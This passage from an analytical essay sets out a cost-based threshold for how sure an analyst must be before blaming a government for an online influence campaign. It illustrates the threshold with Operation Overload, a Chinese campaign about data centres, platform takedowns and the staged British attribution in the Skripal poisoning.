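How much proof to demand depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the government is responsible, *F* the harm of accusing an innocent government and *S* the harm of staying silent about a guilty one. Accusing does less harm on average when

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *S*).

If falsely accusing a state is four times as harmful as failing to accuse a guilty one, the accuser needs to be at least 80% sure. An analyst who is 25% sure should accuse only if failing to accuse a guilty state is more than three times as harmful as a false accusation.

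In a diplomatic dispute, *F* is usually large. The accused government can retaliate, and a charge that is discredited makes later, better-founded ones easier to deny. Ordinary people are also harmed, because their opinions start to look like foreign propaganda. DiResta warns that politicians may use the Chinese posts about data centres to dismiss real American opposition, as some on the left did with "Russian bots" after 2016.

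Staying silent about a campaign also has drawbacks. The EEAS found that Operation Overload sometimes published fake videos within 24 to 48 hours of an event, while the records that identify a sponsor can take months or years to emerge. Delay also gives operators time to gain followers. OpenAI exposed the data centre campaign in June 2026, nearly three months before X announced its removals.

Most of the harm of silence, however, comes from leaving the accounts alone, and platforms can act against them without naming a government. Twitter suspended fake accounts promoting the Chinese ambassador in Britain although the Oxford researchers had not identified a sponsor. Researchers can also warn the public that a video is fake, or that one operator runs sixty accounts, as soon as they can prove it. These measures lower *S*, which raises the proof needed to blame a state.

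Governments can also make an accusation in stages. In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Eight days later the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible, and six months later Britain named two Russian military intelligence officers as suspects. May could say this so early because the poison was a type of nerve agent developed in Russia, which few others could have obtained. Bots don't narrow the list of suspects in this way, because anyone with a few hundred dollars can obtain them.
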